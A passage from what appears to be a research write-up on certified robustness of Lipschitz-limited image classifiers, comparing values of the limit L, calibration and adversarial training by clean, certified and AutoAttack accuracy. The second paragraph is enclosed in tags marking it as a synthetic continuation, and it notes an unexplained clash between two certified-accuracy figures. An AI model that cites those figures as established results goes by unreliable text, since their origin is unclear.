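| L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| Calibrated limit | 86.6 | 0.8 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| Calibrated limit, larger offset | 76.9 | 1.2 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Loosening the limit from 1 to 4 improved every measure in the table, so the tightest limit reduced accuracy without adding robustness. Loosening it further, from 4 to 32, raised clean accuracy by 8.5 points but lowered certified accuracy by 31 points. Adversarial training gave about the same clean accuracy as the calibrated network and 19 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack, but it provides no certificate and the resulting network was much less well calibrated.

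Calibration is a reasonable way to choose L when confidence matters, but it doesn't maximise certified accuracy, which was far higher at L = 4. A larger offset in the loss makes the calibrated network more robust. The calibrated L also rose with the amount of data, from 5.2 with 1,000 training images to 34.7 with 50,000, and clean accuracy rose from 52.5% to 86.9%. Certified accuracy was highest with 10,000 images, at 37.6%, and fell to 25.8% with 50,000, so data beyond 10,000 images improved only clean accuracy. The main comparison gives a certified accuracy of 34.5% for what appears to be the same 50,000-image setting, and Chiron and colleagues do not explain the difference.
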